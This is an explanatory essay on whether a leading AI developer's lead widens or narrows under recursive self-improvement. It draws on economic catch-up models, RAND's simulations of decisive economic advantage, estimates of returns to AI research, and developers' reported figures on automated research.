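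Suppose the research for each new GPT model costs $10 billion. OpenAI has spent $20 billion getting from GPT-6 to GPT-8, while a follower has paid only for access to GPT-8. Both now face the same $10 billion step to GPT-9, and both can use GPT-8 to do the research. Recursive self-improvement could therefore make a lead easier to lose, because as more of a company's research ability comes from its model rather than its staff, selling the model gives rivals more of that ability.

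The example leaves out some of the leader's advantages. OpenAI has GPT-8 before its customers do, so it can start on GPT-9 earlier. A follower that buys access to GPT-8 gets a similar research workforce, but not the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), training data or code. It would have to recreate much of this before it could build something better, although GPT-8 could help. It would also need enough compute to train its own equivalent of GPT-9.

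One reply is that leaders will withhold their best models. A leader could use its strongest system internally and sell a weaker general model, a strong but narrow one, or only the products that its AI makes. If research requires running the model on a very large scale, the leader could instead limit each customer's use of it. Companies already do some of this. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of some models so that competitors cannot train on it, and it has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. The systems behind the acceleration at Anthropic were also unreleased.

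Even a short delay could matter if the loop is fast. Suppose a leader keeps each new model to itself for four months. If it builds a new generation every year, customers have the latest model for eight months out of twelve. If it builds one every two months, the public model is always two generations old, and a follower using it for research has a much weaker model than the leader does.

Whitfill doubts that a leader selling its best model could stop competitors, legally or technically, from using it for research. A contract can forbid customers to build rival models, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer in another country. Technical controls would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming and mathematics, and a determined rival could buy access through another company. Withholding the model avoids the problem, unless someone steals the weights or another developer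 sells a model nearly as good.

If a follower can build GPT-9 for a third of the total cost, OpenAI might have done better to let another company pay for GPT-7 and GPT-8. Economists have studied the same problem with countries, and their models of catching up show more precisely when a follower keeps pace.

### The Nelson–Phelps model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain how education affects the adoption of new technology. They had noticed that better-educated American farmers took up productive innovations earlier. In their model, T is the level of technology that would prevail if everyone adopted the best available techniques immediately, and A is the level actually in use. Applied to AI, T is the frontier and A is the follower's level:

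growth rate of A = φ × (T/A − 1)

φ (phi) measures how quickly the follower absorbs what is available. In the original model it rises with education. The term in brackets is the gap between the frontier and the follower, divided by the follower's level. If the frontier is twice the follower's level, this term equals 1 and the follower grows at rate φ. If the frontier is three times as high, the follower grows twice as fast, because it has more to copy.

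This makes the gap correct itself. If the follower grows more slowly than the frontier, the gap widens, which speeds up the follower until the two growth rates match. If it grows faster, the gap narrows and the follower slows down. When the frontier grows at a constant rate λ (lambda), the ratio settles at:

T/A = 1 + λ/φ

The calendar lag is then ln(T/A)/λ, the time the frontier took to grow by a factor of T/A.

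If φ is 1 a year and the frontier grows at a continuous rate of 1.4 a year (about fourfold annually), the frontier settles at 2.4 times the follower's level, and the lag is 7.5 months. If AI research speeds up and the frontier grows at 5.6 a year (about 270-fold annually), the ratio rises to 6.6, but the lag falls to four months. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real developers.

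The lag falls because, for a while, the follower is covering ground that the leader covered at the old, slow pace. The follower is still growing at 1.4 when the leader accelerates, but it speeds up as the frontier moves away because it has more to absorb. It therefore covers that ground faster than the leader did. Most of the adjustment takes about four months.

The table adds a case in which AI also lets the follower absorb advances four times as fast. The last column shows how long the follower would take to reach 90 percent of the frontier if the frontier stopped moving. In this model the follower never reaches 100 percent, because it slows down as the gap closes.

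| Case | Frontier's growth | φ | Frontier compared with follower | Lag | Time to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the acceleration | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 times | 7.5 months | 21 months |
| Research speeds up | 5.6 | 1 | 6.6 times | 4 months | 26 months |
| Research and absorption speed up | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 times | 1.9 months | 5 months |

In the second case, the follower trails by less time but by a larger gap in capability, and it takes slightly longer to catch up with a leader that halts. The follower does at least as well on every measure only when absorption speeds up too.

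Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model in which the lag is fixed. With a fixed lag of 7.5 months, the same acceleration would raise the ratio from 2.4 to about 33. They found a fixed lag unreasonable because people should adopt new techniques sooner when doing so is more profitable. If AI companies behave the same way, a faster frontier will give followers a stronger reason to copy quickly.

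In the model, the follower can at best keep pace from behind, because everything it gains comes from the frontier. If the frontier keeps accelerating, as in the strongest versions of recursive self-improvement, the gap never becomes steady. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's keeps rising, even while the time lag between them shrinks towards zero.

### A follower that cannot keep pace

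Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, changed the model in two ways. They gave the follower some growth of its own, g, and they considered another formula for copying. In the Nelson–Phelps version, which they call exponential diffusion, the follower's growth rate is:

g + c × (T/A − 1)

Here c plays the same part as φ. In the alternative, called logistic diffusion, it is:

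g + c × (1 − A/T)

The formulas give almost the same result when the follower is close behind, but very different results when it is far behind. In the exponential version, the follower's growth rate rises without limit as the gap widens, while in the logistic version copying never adds more than c to that rate, however large the gap. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that distant technologies may be harder to adopt, for instance because they suit a country with more capital or more skilled workers.

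Because of that limit, the follower can fall behind for good. If the leader grows faster than g + c, the follower cannot match its pace even when copying as fast as possible, and the ratio between them grows without end. If the leader grows more slowly than g + c, the ratio settles at a steady value. With c and g fixed, the starting distance does not affect which of these happens, so even a follower that starts very far behind will reach a steady ratio if it can absorb advances quickly enough.

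An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the formula. The leader grows at 1.4 a year, the follower's own research gives it 0.9, and c is 1. AI then makes both sides' research four times as fast, which raises the rates to 5.6 and 3.6. Each cell gives the leader's level divided by the follower's, once that ratio has stopped changing.

| Case | Exponential diffusion | Logistic diffusion |
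|---|---|---|
| Before the acceleration | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Research four times as fast, absorption unchanged | 3 times | Grows without limit |
| Research and absorption both four times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 times |

In the case without a limit, the follower eventually grows at a rate of 4.6 a year and the leader at 5.6. The leader's advantage then multiplies by about 2.7 every year, and the lag grows by about two months a year. The follower was keeping pace before the acceleration, and its own research sped up as much as the leader's, but it falls behind because its ability to absorb the leader's advances did not speed up too.

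Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and treated the United States as the leader. The data favoured the logistic version. By their estimate, a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per person in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than America's. Twenty-seven countries were below that level, and 22 of them fell further behind over the next 35 years. Most of the others caught up to some extent. By 1995 the estimated threshold had risen to 1.95 years, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

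Benhabib and Spiegel say that the 22 out of 27 is not a formal test, and they had estimated the threshold from the same data. The result still suggests that falling behind permanently is possible but unusual, and that countries can escape by investing in their ability to learn. The main followers in AI are well-funded organisations with expert researchers, so they are more like the countries that caught up. But US productivity grew by a few percent a year at most, and a threshold that is easy to clear at that speed could be very hard to clear if the frontier grows severalfold a year.

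They also argue that imitation must cost something and innovation must bring some advantage, or everyone would wait for somebody else to go first. In one model they review, by economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, innovating is cheaper for the leading country and imitating is cheaper for the follower. For AI companies, the reward for going first might be several months of sales before rivals arrive. Following can therefore be much cheaper than leading and still leave a reason to lead, but it cannot be free and instant for long.

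### What followers must be able to obtain and use

Both formulas assume that the follower can learn from the leader's current level. Nelson and Phelps defined T as techniques available to anyone able to adopt them, which excludes an AI company's secret methods. One way to model secrecy is to assume that followers learn only from the level the leader had reached some time earlier. When the frontier grows at 5.6 a year and φ is 1, a six-month delay raises the lag from four months to ten and the leader's advantage from 6.6 times to about 108 times. Before the acceleration, the same delay would only have doubled the advantage, from 2.4 times to 4.8.

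To keep up through leaks, followers therefore need the delay to be short compared with the time the frontier takes to double. Leaks that keep rivals close today might be too slow during an intelligence explosion. How long advances now take to spread, including through distillation, is an empirical question. Kokotajlo's corrected argument is also relevant, because a follower depends less on leaks from the leader when most new ideas come from elsewhere.

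A follower's ability to absorb advances also has to grow. For Nelson and Phelps, this ability came from education, but for an AI developer it would come from researchers, compute and increasingly the developer's own AI systems. A follower's AI could read a leaked method, write the code and run the tests much faster than people could. That would raise φ, as in the most favourable row of each table. But if Bostrom is right that imitation gets harder as the gap grows, φ would decrease as the follower fell further behind, and its distance from the leader would matter after all.

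How easily a follower can obtain and use an advance depends on the form it comes in. Even a rival far behind can use a model it buys without understanding how the leader built it, but the leader can stop selling the model. A research idea is harder to withhold once many employees know it, but the follower needs the skill and compute to make it work. For example, a method that helps only when run on a million chips is of little use to a company with fifty thousand.

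## The case that the outcome depends on the balance of forces

The third position is that a lead could grow or shrink, depending on whether the forces that widen it are stronger than those that narrow it. In RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma built a mathematical model of two economies competing over advanced AI. He found that a leader could pull away even without recursive self-improvement, by learning from wide use of its AI or by spending its extra income on compute. But in his simulations, these two routes seldom led to extreme gaps.

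A leader has a decisive economic advantage only if, barring a large outside shock, economic feedback leaves the follower with no feasible policy that would restore the balance in time to matter. A widening gap alone is not enough. Sytsma adds that such an advantage need not be permanent, because the conditions behind it can change.

He measures the outcome in income because rivals can have equally good AI models and still differ economically. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that such efficiency can close a gap in capability without closing gaps in how widely an economy uses AI or how many data centres it has.

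### What the model tracks

Each economy produces a single good using capital, human workers and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any job a person can. The model follows up to four gaps between leader and follower:

- Δx, the technology gap, is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- Δz, the deployment gap, is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses.
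- Δh, the hardware gap, is the difference in the compute available to run AI.
- Δκ, the capital gap, is the difference in other capital, such as factories and equipment.

All four are differences between logarithms. A gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a tenfold lead becomes a hundredfold one.

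The gap in income per person, Δy, combines the others:

Δy = α Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader suddenly has twice the follower's technology and twice its deployment, but the same capital per person. Its income per person is then about 2.6 times the follower's. The higher productivity attracts investment, and the ratio rises to four once capital has fully adjusted. This adjustment is immediate in one version of the model and takes years in the other.

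### The gap equations

Three equations describe how the technology, deployment and hardware gaps change from year to year:

Change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if it does)

Change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware. (This φ is not the absorption rate in the Nelson–Phelps model.) These three terms fade after a few months or years, and the remaining terms then determine what happens to the lead. The table gives the range from which Sytsma drew each remaining term, as a rate per year.

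| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap widens by itself (above 0) or closes by itself (below 0) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
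| μ | How much a lead in income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is −0.14, the logarithmic gap halves in about five years, which would turn a fourfold lead into a twofold one. Recursive self-improvement enters the model as a positive λx, which means that the leader's better technology helps it improve faster than diffusion helps the follower.

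Sytsma drew on historical evidence for several of these ranges. For the negative half of λx, he used studies of how quickly research results become obsolete, typically about 15 percent a year. For λz he used smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption, and for λh he used the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ corresponds to extra AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year. The low end is close to what the world now spends on cloud computing, and the high end would be spending on a wartime scale. He had no data for β or ρ, so he let their effects range from none to dominant.

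### Three routes to divergence

Suppose first that both sides have plenty of hardware. Once the head start has faded, the lead dies away only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

If either condition fails, any lead, however small, keeps growing. The simplest case is when λx is positive. Since λz is always negative, λxλz is then negative too, while βρ is never negative, so the second condition fails whatever the other values are. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

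The second route is a loop between deployment and learning, and it can work even when technology leaks to the follower. Better technology leads to wider use, which generates data and experience that improve the technology. If the technology gap held steady, the deployment gap would settle at ρΔx/λz, where λz is the rate at which deployment gaps close. That deployment gap widens the technology gap, while diffusion narrows it at rate λx. The widening effect is stronger when βρ > λxλz. For example, if technology and deployment gaps each close at 0.2 a year, λxλz is 0.04, so it is enough for β and ρ each to be slightly above 0.2.

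A shortage of hardware changes the loop, because AI that nobody can run teaches its developer nothing. The usable deployment gap is then the hardware gap, and the leader can widen it only by buying more hardware. This opens the third route, reinvestment. Higher income pays for hardware, more hardware allows wider use, wider use improves the technology, and better technology raises income again. The lead grows if:

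βμ > λx(λh + μ)

When λx is negative, the right-hand side is the rate at which technology diffuses times the rate at which the hardware gap closes, after allowing for reinvestment. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader, because the richer side can afford more chips.

Sytsma gives an example in which technology, deployment and hardware gaps all close at 0.2 a year and AI is only as productive as a person. The feedback between use and technology is very strong, with β and ρ both at 0.9, and μ is 0.1. With plenty of hardware, the logarithmic gap would double about once a year. A hardware shortage slows the doubling to about once every four and a half years, but the gap still grows.

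Slow investment in other capital also delays the income gap but does not prevent it. When hardware is plentiful, the conditions for divergence do not change. When hardware is scarce, the full list of conditions is longer, but the lead still grows whenever the inequality for reinvestment holds.

Neither the deployment loop nor the reinvestment loop needs AI to do AI research. A country could fall steadily behind even if it obtained every new method within a few years, because its rival would be using AI more widely and building more data centres in the meantime.

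### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times for 20 simulated years each, covering head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months with both fast and slow capital. He drew the uncertain parameters independently, with every value in a range equally likely. He checked whether the lead was growing or fading, and whether the leader's income had reached 100 times the follower's. If their incomes started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio in 20 years.

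The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts, as percentages of runs.

| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

The lead reached 100-fold in 51 percent of the 4,000 runs, grew by less than that in 28 percent and faded in about 21 percent. Longer head starts made extreme gaps more common but left the share of fading leads almost unchanged. That share barely moved because the equations' conditions for divergence do not include the size or length of the head start.

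The runs in the middle group meet the mathematical test for divergence, but after 20 years they were not close to giving the leader a decisive advantage. The leader's income was by then on average only 1.3 times the follower's. The gap was growing, but a follower with about three quarters of the leader's income still has many options.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and the deployment loop drove two. The deployment loop is rare at this stage because rapid deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage, after which the leader depends on reinvestment. The essay *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and about 10 years with it, though some runs with it took only three.

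### What interventions achieved

Sytsma next asked whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap after falling well behind. He changed some of the parameters and restarted each of those runs from the point when the leader's income passed five times the follower's.

He tested two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, disrupts its supply chains and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. The table gives the percentage of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

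| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, but the contrast is large. Denial works on the accumulation routes because it weakens several links at once, so a loop that was barely strong enough to grow starts to shrink.

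Acting earlier helped too. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps when the follower began early and 11.5 percent when it waited until the fivefold mark. RAND concludes that timing matters more than force for both kinds of divergence. The runs without self-reinforcing technology fit that conclusion less well. In those runs, strong denial begun at the fivefold mark still prevented nearly all extreme gaps, while weak denial prevented fewer than a third. The success rate of strong denial also changed little between the earlier starting points.

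The poor results against self-reinforcing technology depend partly on how Sytsma defined the policies. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, although λx can be as high as 0.50, so it can stop technology from reinforcing itself only if λx started below 0.06. Sytsma did not test policies that cut the leader's research speed much more or gave the follower automated research of its own, and either could do better.

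The results also do not fit his definition well. If strong denial is feasible and prevents more than nine in ten of the extreme gaps caused by accumulation, most of those leads were not decisive. They could have been decisive if denial is not feasible, perhaps because the leader makes its own chips. The model does not show whether denial is feasible, because it does not include the follower's ability to carry out the policy.

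### How far the results depend on the inputs

Most of the divergence in the simulations comes from the range chosen for λx. Sytsma draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of draws should be positive. When hardware is plentiful, any positive λx makes the lead grow, and within Sytsma's ranges it also does so when hardware is scarce. At least that share of runs should therefore diverge, whatever the other parameters are. If the range had stopped at 0.10, the minimum would have been 25 percent.

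About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λx. The lead faded in roughly 840 runs, so about 660 of the 1,500, or about 44 percent, must have diverged anyway. Only 82 reached a 100-fold gap. In this model, accumulation alone often widens a lead but rarely makes it enormous within 20 years.

Even the 44 percent depends on parameter ranges that nobody can check. Sytsma had no data for two of the parameters, β and ρ. If technology and deployment gaps each close at 0.2 a year, about five in six pairs of values for these two satisfy the inequality for the deployment loop. He describes the simulations as a way to explore what could happen rather than as forecasts, and their percentages are not probabilities that a real leader would pull away.

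Sytsma reports that the results changed little when he altered capital's share of income, the depreciation rate or the 100-fold threshold. In these checks he did not change the range of λx or the form of the equations, and most of the outcome depends on those.

### Where the upper limit on λx comes from

Sytsma took his upper limit from work on automated AI research by Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They asked how fast AI would progress if AI did all the research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Their question concerns the pace of progress, so he had to convert their estimates into a gap between two rivals:

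upper limit on λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software. At that rate, the value of a given amount of compute doubles about every six months. Automation multiplies the rate by m, which Sytsma sets at 4. He assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap (s = 0.5) and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up is unavailable to the follower (θ = 0.25). The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

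The calculation applies only if the leader automates its research, the follower does not, and part of the speed-up stays private. The limit would be about 1 if θ were 0.5, but it would fall to 0 if θ were 0, and no run would then have self-reinforcing technology. The range of λx therefore includes a guess about how fast advances spread, which is one of the main things in dispute.

The way the number enters the equation is also a problem. The formula compares a leader growing at one constant rate with a follower growing at a lower constant rate, so the logarithmic gap grows by the same amount every year, however large it already is. In Sytsma's equations, φ, the temporary head start in technology, has this effect. But he uses the number as a limit on λx, which multiplies the existing gap and so makes it grow faster and faster.

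The two readings lead to very different outcomes if the follower automates its research one year after the leader. If 0.53 is treated as φ, the leader gets about 1.7 times ahead during that year, and the effect ends when the follower has the same speed-up. Treating it as λx instead makes any lead widen indefinitely, as though the follower never automated. A constant advantage of 0.53 a year would produce a 100-fold technology gap in about nine years, but only if the follower went without automated research that whole time.

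λx could still be positive if research sped up enough, as technology improved, to more than offset diffusion. Measuring it would require evidence on how much faster research runs at higher levels of capability, which Sytsma's formula does not contain. In Gan's model, by contrast, each country's research speeds up with its own capability, and diffusion is a separate term that closes a fixed share of the gap each month. A follower that reaches the leader's earlier level therefore gets the same increase in research productivity that the leader got at that level.

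### A growing gap with an unchanged lag

Even if λx were truly positive, that would not show that the follower takes longer than the leader to make the same progress. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and the logarithm of each one's technology grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year. The gap between them then grows as it would in Sytsma's equation with a λx of 0.5. If the leader starts 1.25 times ahead, it is about 88 times ahead six years later, even though the follower is still six months behind.

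His test for divergence counts this as a growing lead, and the lead in income does grow. But the model tracks gaps in capability and income rather than time, so it cannot be used to distinguish this case from one in which the time lag itself grows.

### Catch-up that strengthens with the gap

In Sytsma's equations, each gap closes or widens at a rate proportional to its size. So if self-reinforcement is stronger than diffusion when the two sides are almost level, it is stronger at every distance, and the lead grows forever. He notes that followers might instead close a larger share of the gap in a given time when they are further behind. Fewer leads would then grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap.

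To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose self-reinforcement alone would widen the gap at 0.5 a year, and the follower copies as in the Nelson–Phelps model with an absorption rate of 0.1. When the leader and follower are nearly level, the gap grows at about 0.4 a year. In Sytsma's equations it would keep growing at that rate without limit, but with Nelson–Phelps copying the gap stops growing when the leader is about 14 times ahead.

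If a follower that is far behind can absorb only a limited amount from the leader, small leads might close while large ones keep growing. A model with constant rates cannot produce that result.

Self-reinforcement may not be constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a single system for developing AI rather than two rivals, and lets the strength of the loop change as capability rises. Whether growth runs away depends on that strength, on how much harder further improvements become, and on how long an improvement takes to speed up later research. If improvements get harder quickly enough, the equivalent of λx could be above 0 for a few years and below 0 afterwards, a change that a run with a fixed value of 0.3 for 20 years leaves out.

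Sytsma lists other simplifications. The model has no third countries or alliances, and it assumes that both sides can control their AI and that AI can replace people in every job. When he relaxed the last assumption, wider deployment added less to output while people still did much of the work, which would weaken the loops that run through deployment during that period.

### What survives

The inequalities do not depend on the ranges. Under Sytsma's equations, followers can fall behind even when advances spread to them, because deployment or reinvestment may widen the gap faster than diffusion closes it. A feedback loop also doesn't guarantee that the leader escapes. Establishing either outcome requires estimates of both rates, and there are none for the feedback between use and technology.

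A leader could therefore pull away without recursive self-improvement, as he argues. The simulations also suggest that such a lead would usually take more than a decade to become extreme, and that determined opposition, if feasible, could often stop it. These conclusions do not depend on the doubtful upper limit for λx.

The simulations are much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement itself. They show that a huge income gap usually follows if a technology lead keeps compounding for many years, but whether it would keep compounding is an assumption of the model. That depends on how much automated research speeds up, how soon the follower automates too, and how much of the leader's progress stays private.

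Watching the gap for a few years might not reveal whether the lead will fade or keep growing. Suppose a leader begins 1.65 times ahead in technology and the other feedback loops are negligible. After two years it would be 1.57 times ahead if λx were −0.05, and 1.74 times ahead if λx were 0.05. The first lead is fading and the second will grow without limit, but the two would be hard to tell apart because measures of AI capability are so rough.

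## Whether AI-run research speeds up, and for how long

Sytsma had to assume how strongly a technology lead reinforces itself, because nobody has measured this for two rivals. Researchers do have evidence on the related question of whether each improvement in AI software makes the next one arrive sooner. They summarise this evidence in one number, r, the returns to research effort.

### How r works

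Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. If the AI researchers make their software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. But the new researchers face harder problems, because earlier ones have already found the easy improvements. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. If the second takes 1.5 times as much work, a workforce twice the size finishes it in three months. If it takes 2.5 times as much, the same workforce needs five months. The table continues both cases for four doublings and adds the borderline case.

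| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | r | Length of four successive doublings, in months | Time to become 16 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 4, 3, 2.3, 1.7 | 11 months |
| 2 times | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 months |
| 2.5 times | 0.76 | 4, 5, 6.3, 7.8 | 23 months |

r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the first row, a steady pace requires 1.5 times the effort for each new doubling, so twice the effort is enough for about 1.7 doublings.

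Chan and colleagues write the relationship as:

rate of improvement in A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, λ measures how much progress responds to extra effort, and r is λ/β. When AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate increases as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

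### What the estimates rest on

The most cited figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

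The estimates of r are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could be below 1 in either of them.

Paper counts also miss a lot of relevant research. Most language models use "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision, but the vision papers behind them are left out of the language-model count. As an alternative, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff numbers and compute from 2022 to 2025. Their growth rates imply an r just below 1. This method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

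Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress that researchers credit to software may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low. And the data measure how much compute developers need to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much they need to run one.

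The estimates also assume that extra researchers can make progress without extra chips for experiments. If researchers need chips in roughly the proportion that OpenAI's spending suggests, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective returns fall to a third of their original value, which puts every central estimate below 1.

Eth and Davidson had examined the same kind of evidence earlier in 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among studies finding that past software progress does not sustain an acceleration by itself. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would slow down, so an explosion depends on AI enlarging the research workforce.

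Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded that returns to software research might be high enough for runaway growth. It judged the evidence inconclusive but said developers should prepare for the possibility. That still seems fair, because the central estimates of r are above 1, but one plausible assumption about experiments is enough to reverse the result.

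### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly research could accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality would raise the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.31, so each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of software progress. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

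The 17 months begin when AI does all the research, which has not happened yet. The calculation also assumes that research starts at today's pace, although full automation might speed it up a lot right away. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could generate enough tokens to match the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading developers employ.

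The result is very sensitive to r. If β is 1 and λ is 1.1, r is 1.1 and each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last, so the tenfold acceleration takes about five years instead of a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues attach the condition that r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears. That condition matters because, with their numbers, the software becomes infinitely good less than two months after the tenfold point. They acknowledge that the formula breaks down at such extremes. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, and it has no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it gives unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time to run.

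### How far automation has gone

Most of the evidence on present automation comes from the developers. Anthropic published the following measurements of its own work in June 2026.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80 percent in May 2026 | Count of code added to its codebase |
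| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 | Count of lines |
| Researchers' output with AI, compared with none | No earlier figure | 4 times as much in March 2026 | Median guess of 130 employees |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | 3 times in May 2025 | 52 times in April 2026 | Timed test |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26 percent in November 2025 | 76 percent in May 2026 | Verdict of a Claude model |

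These figures measure different things, and none measures the speed of AI progress. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, and the true benefit in March was probably somewhat below the fourfold estimate. The 52-fold speed-up is more objective because it can be compared with human performance: a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But the task has a fixed goal and a clear score, which most research lacks.

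A broader measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work.

OpenAI has published less that outsiders can compare. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues quote. The increase shows that OpenAI found the systems useful enough to spend scarce chips on, but it doesn't measure how much research they produced, and the starting share may have been tiny. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

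The overall pace of progress has changed much less than these measures. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace, which is consistent with METR's outside estimate of 1.9 times. A company can therefore produce eight times as much code and still not progress twice as fast. Writing code was only one of the things limiting its progress, and some of the extra code is for work nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

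### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Faster progress does not prove that the loop can run by itself, because developers have also been adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI alone could keep progress accelerating if developers stopped adding them. They call such acceleration self-sustaining, and Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for a software-driven explosion.

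Whether AI-run research speeds up, and for how long, depends on how much the software improves with research effort, how much the AI improves with better software, and how much a better AI adds to research effort. These effects form a loop, which sustains an acceleration if their strengths multiply to more than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the first link, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each one-point increase in a model's score has taken roughly 15 percent more software efficiency, so the loop sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

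Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the third link, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, their productivity has risen about 9 percent per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 percent is too high.

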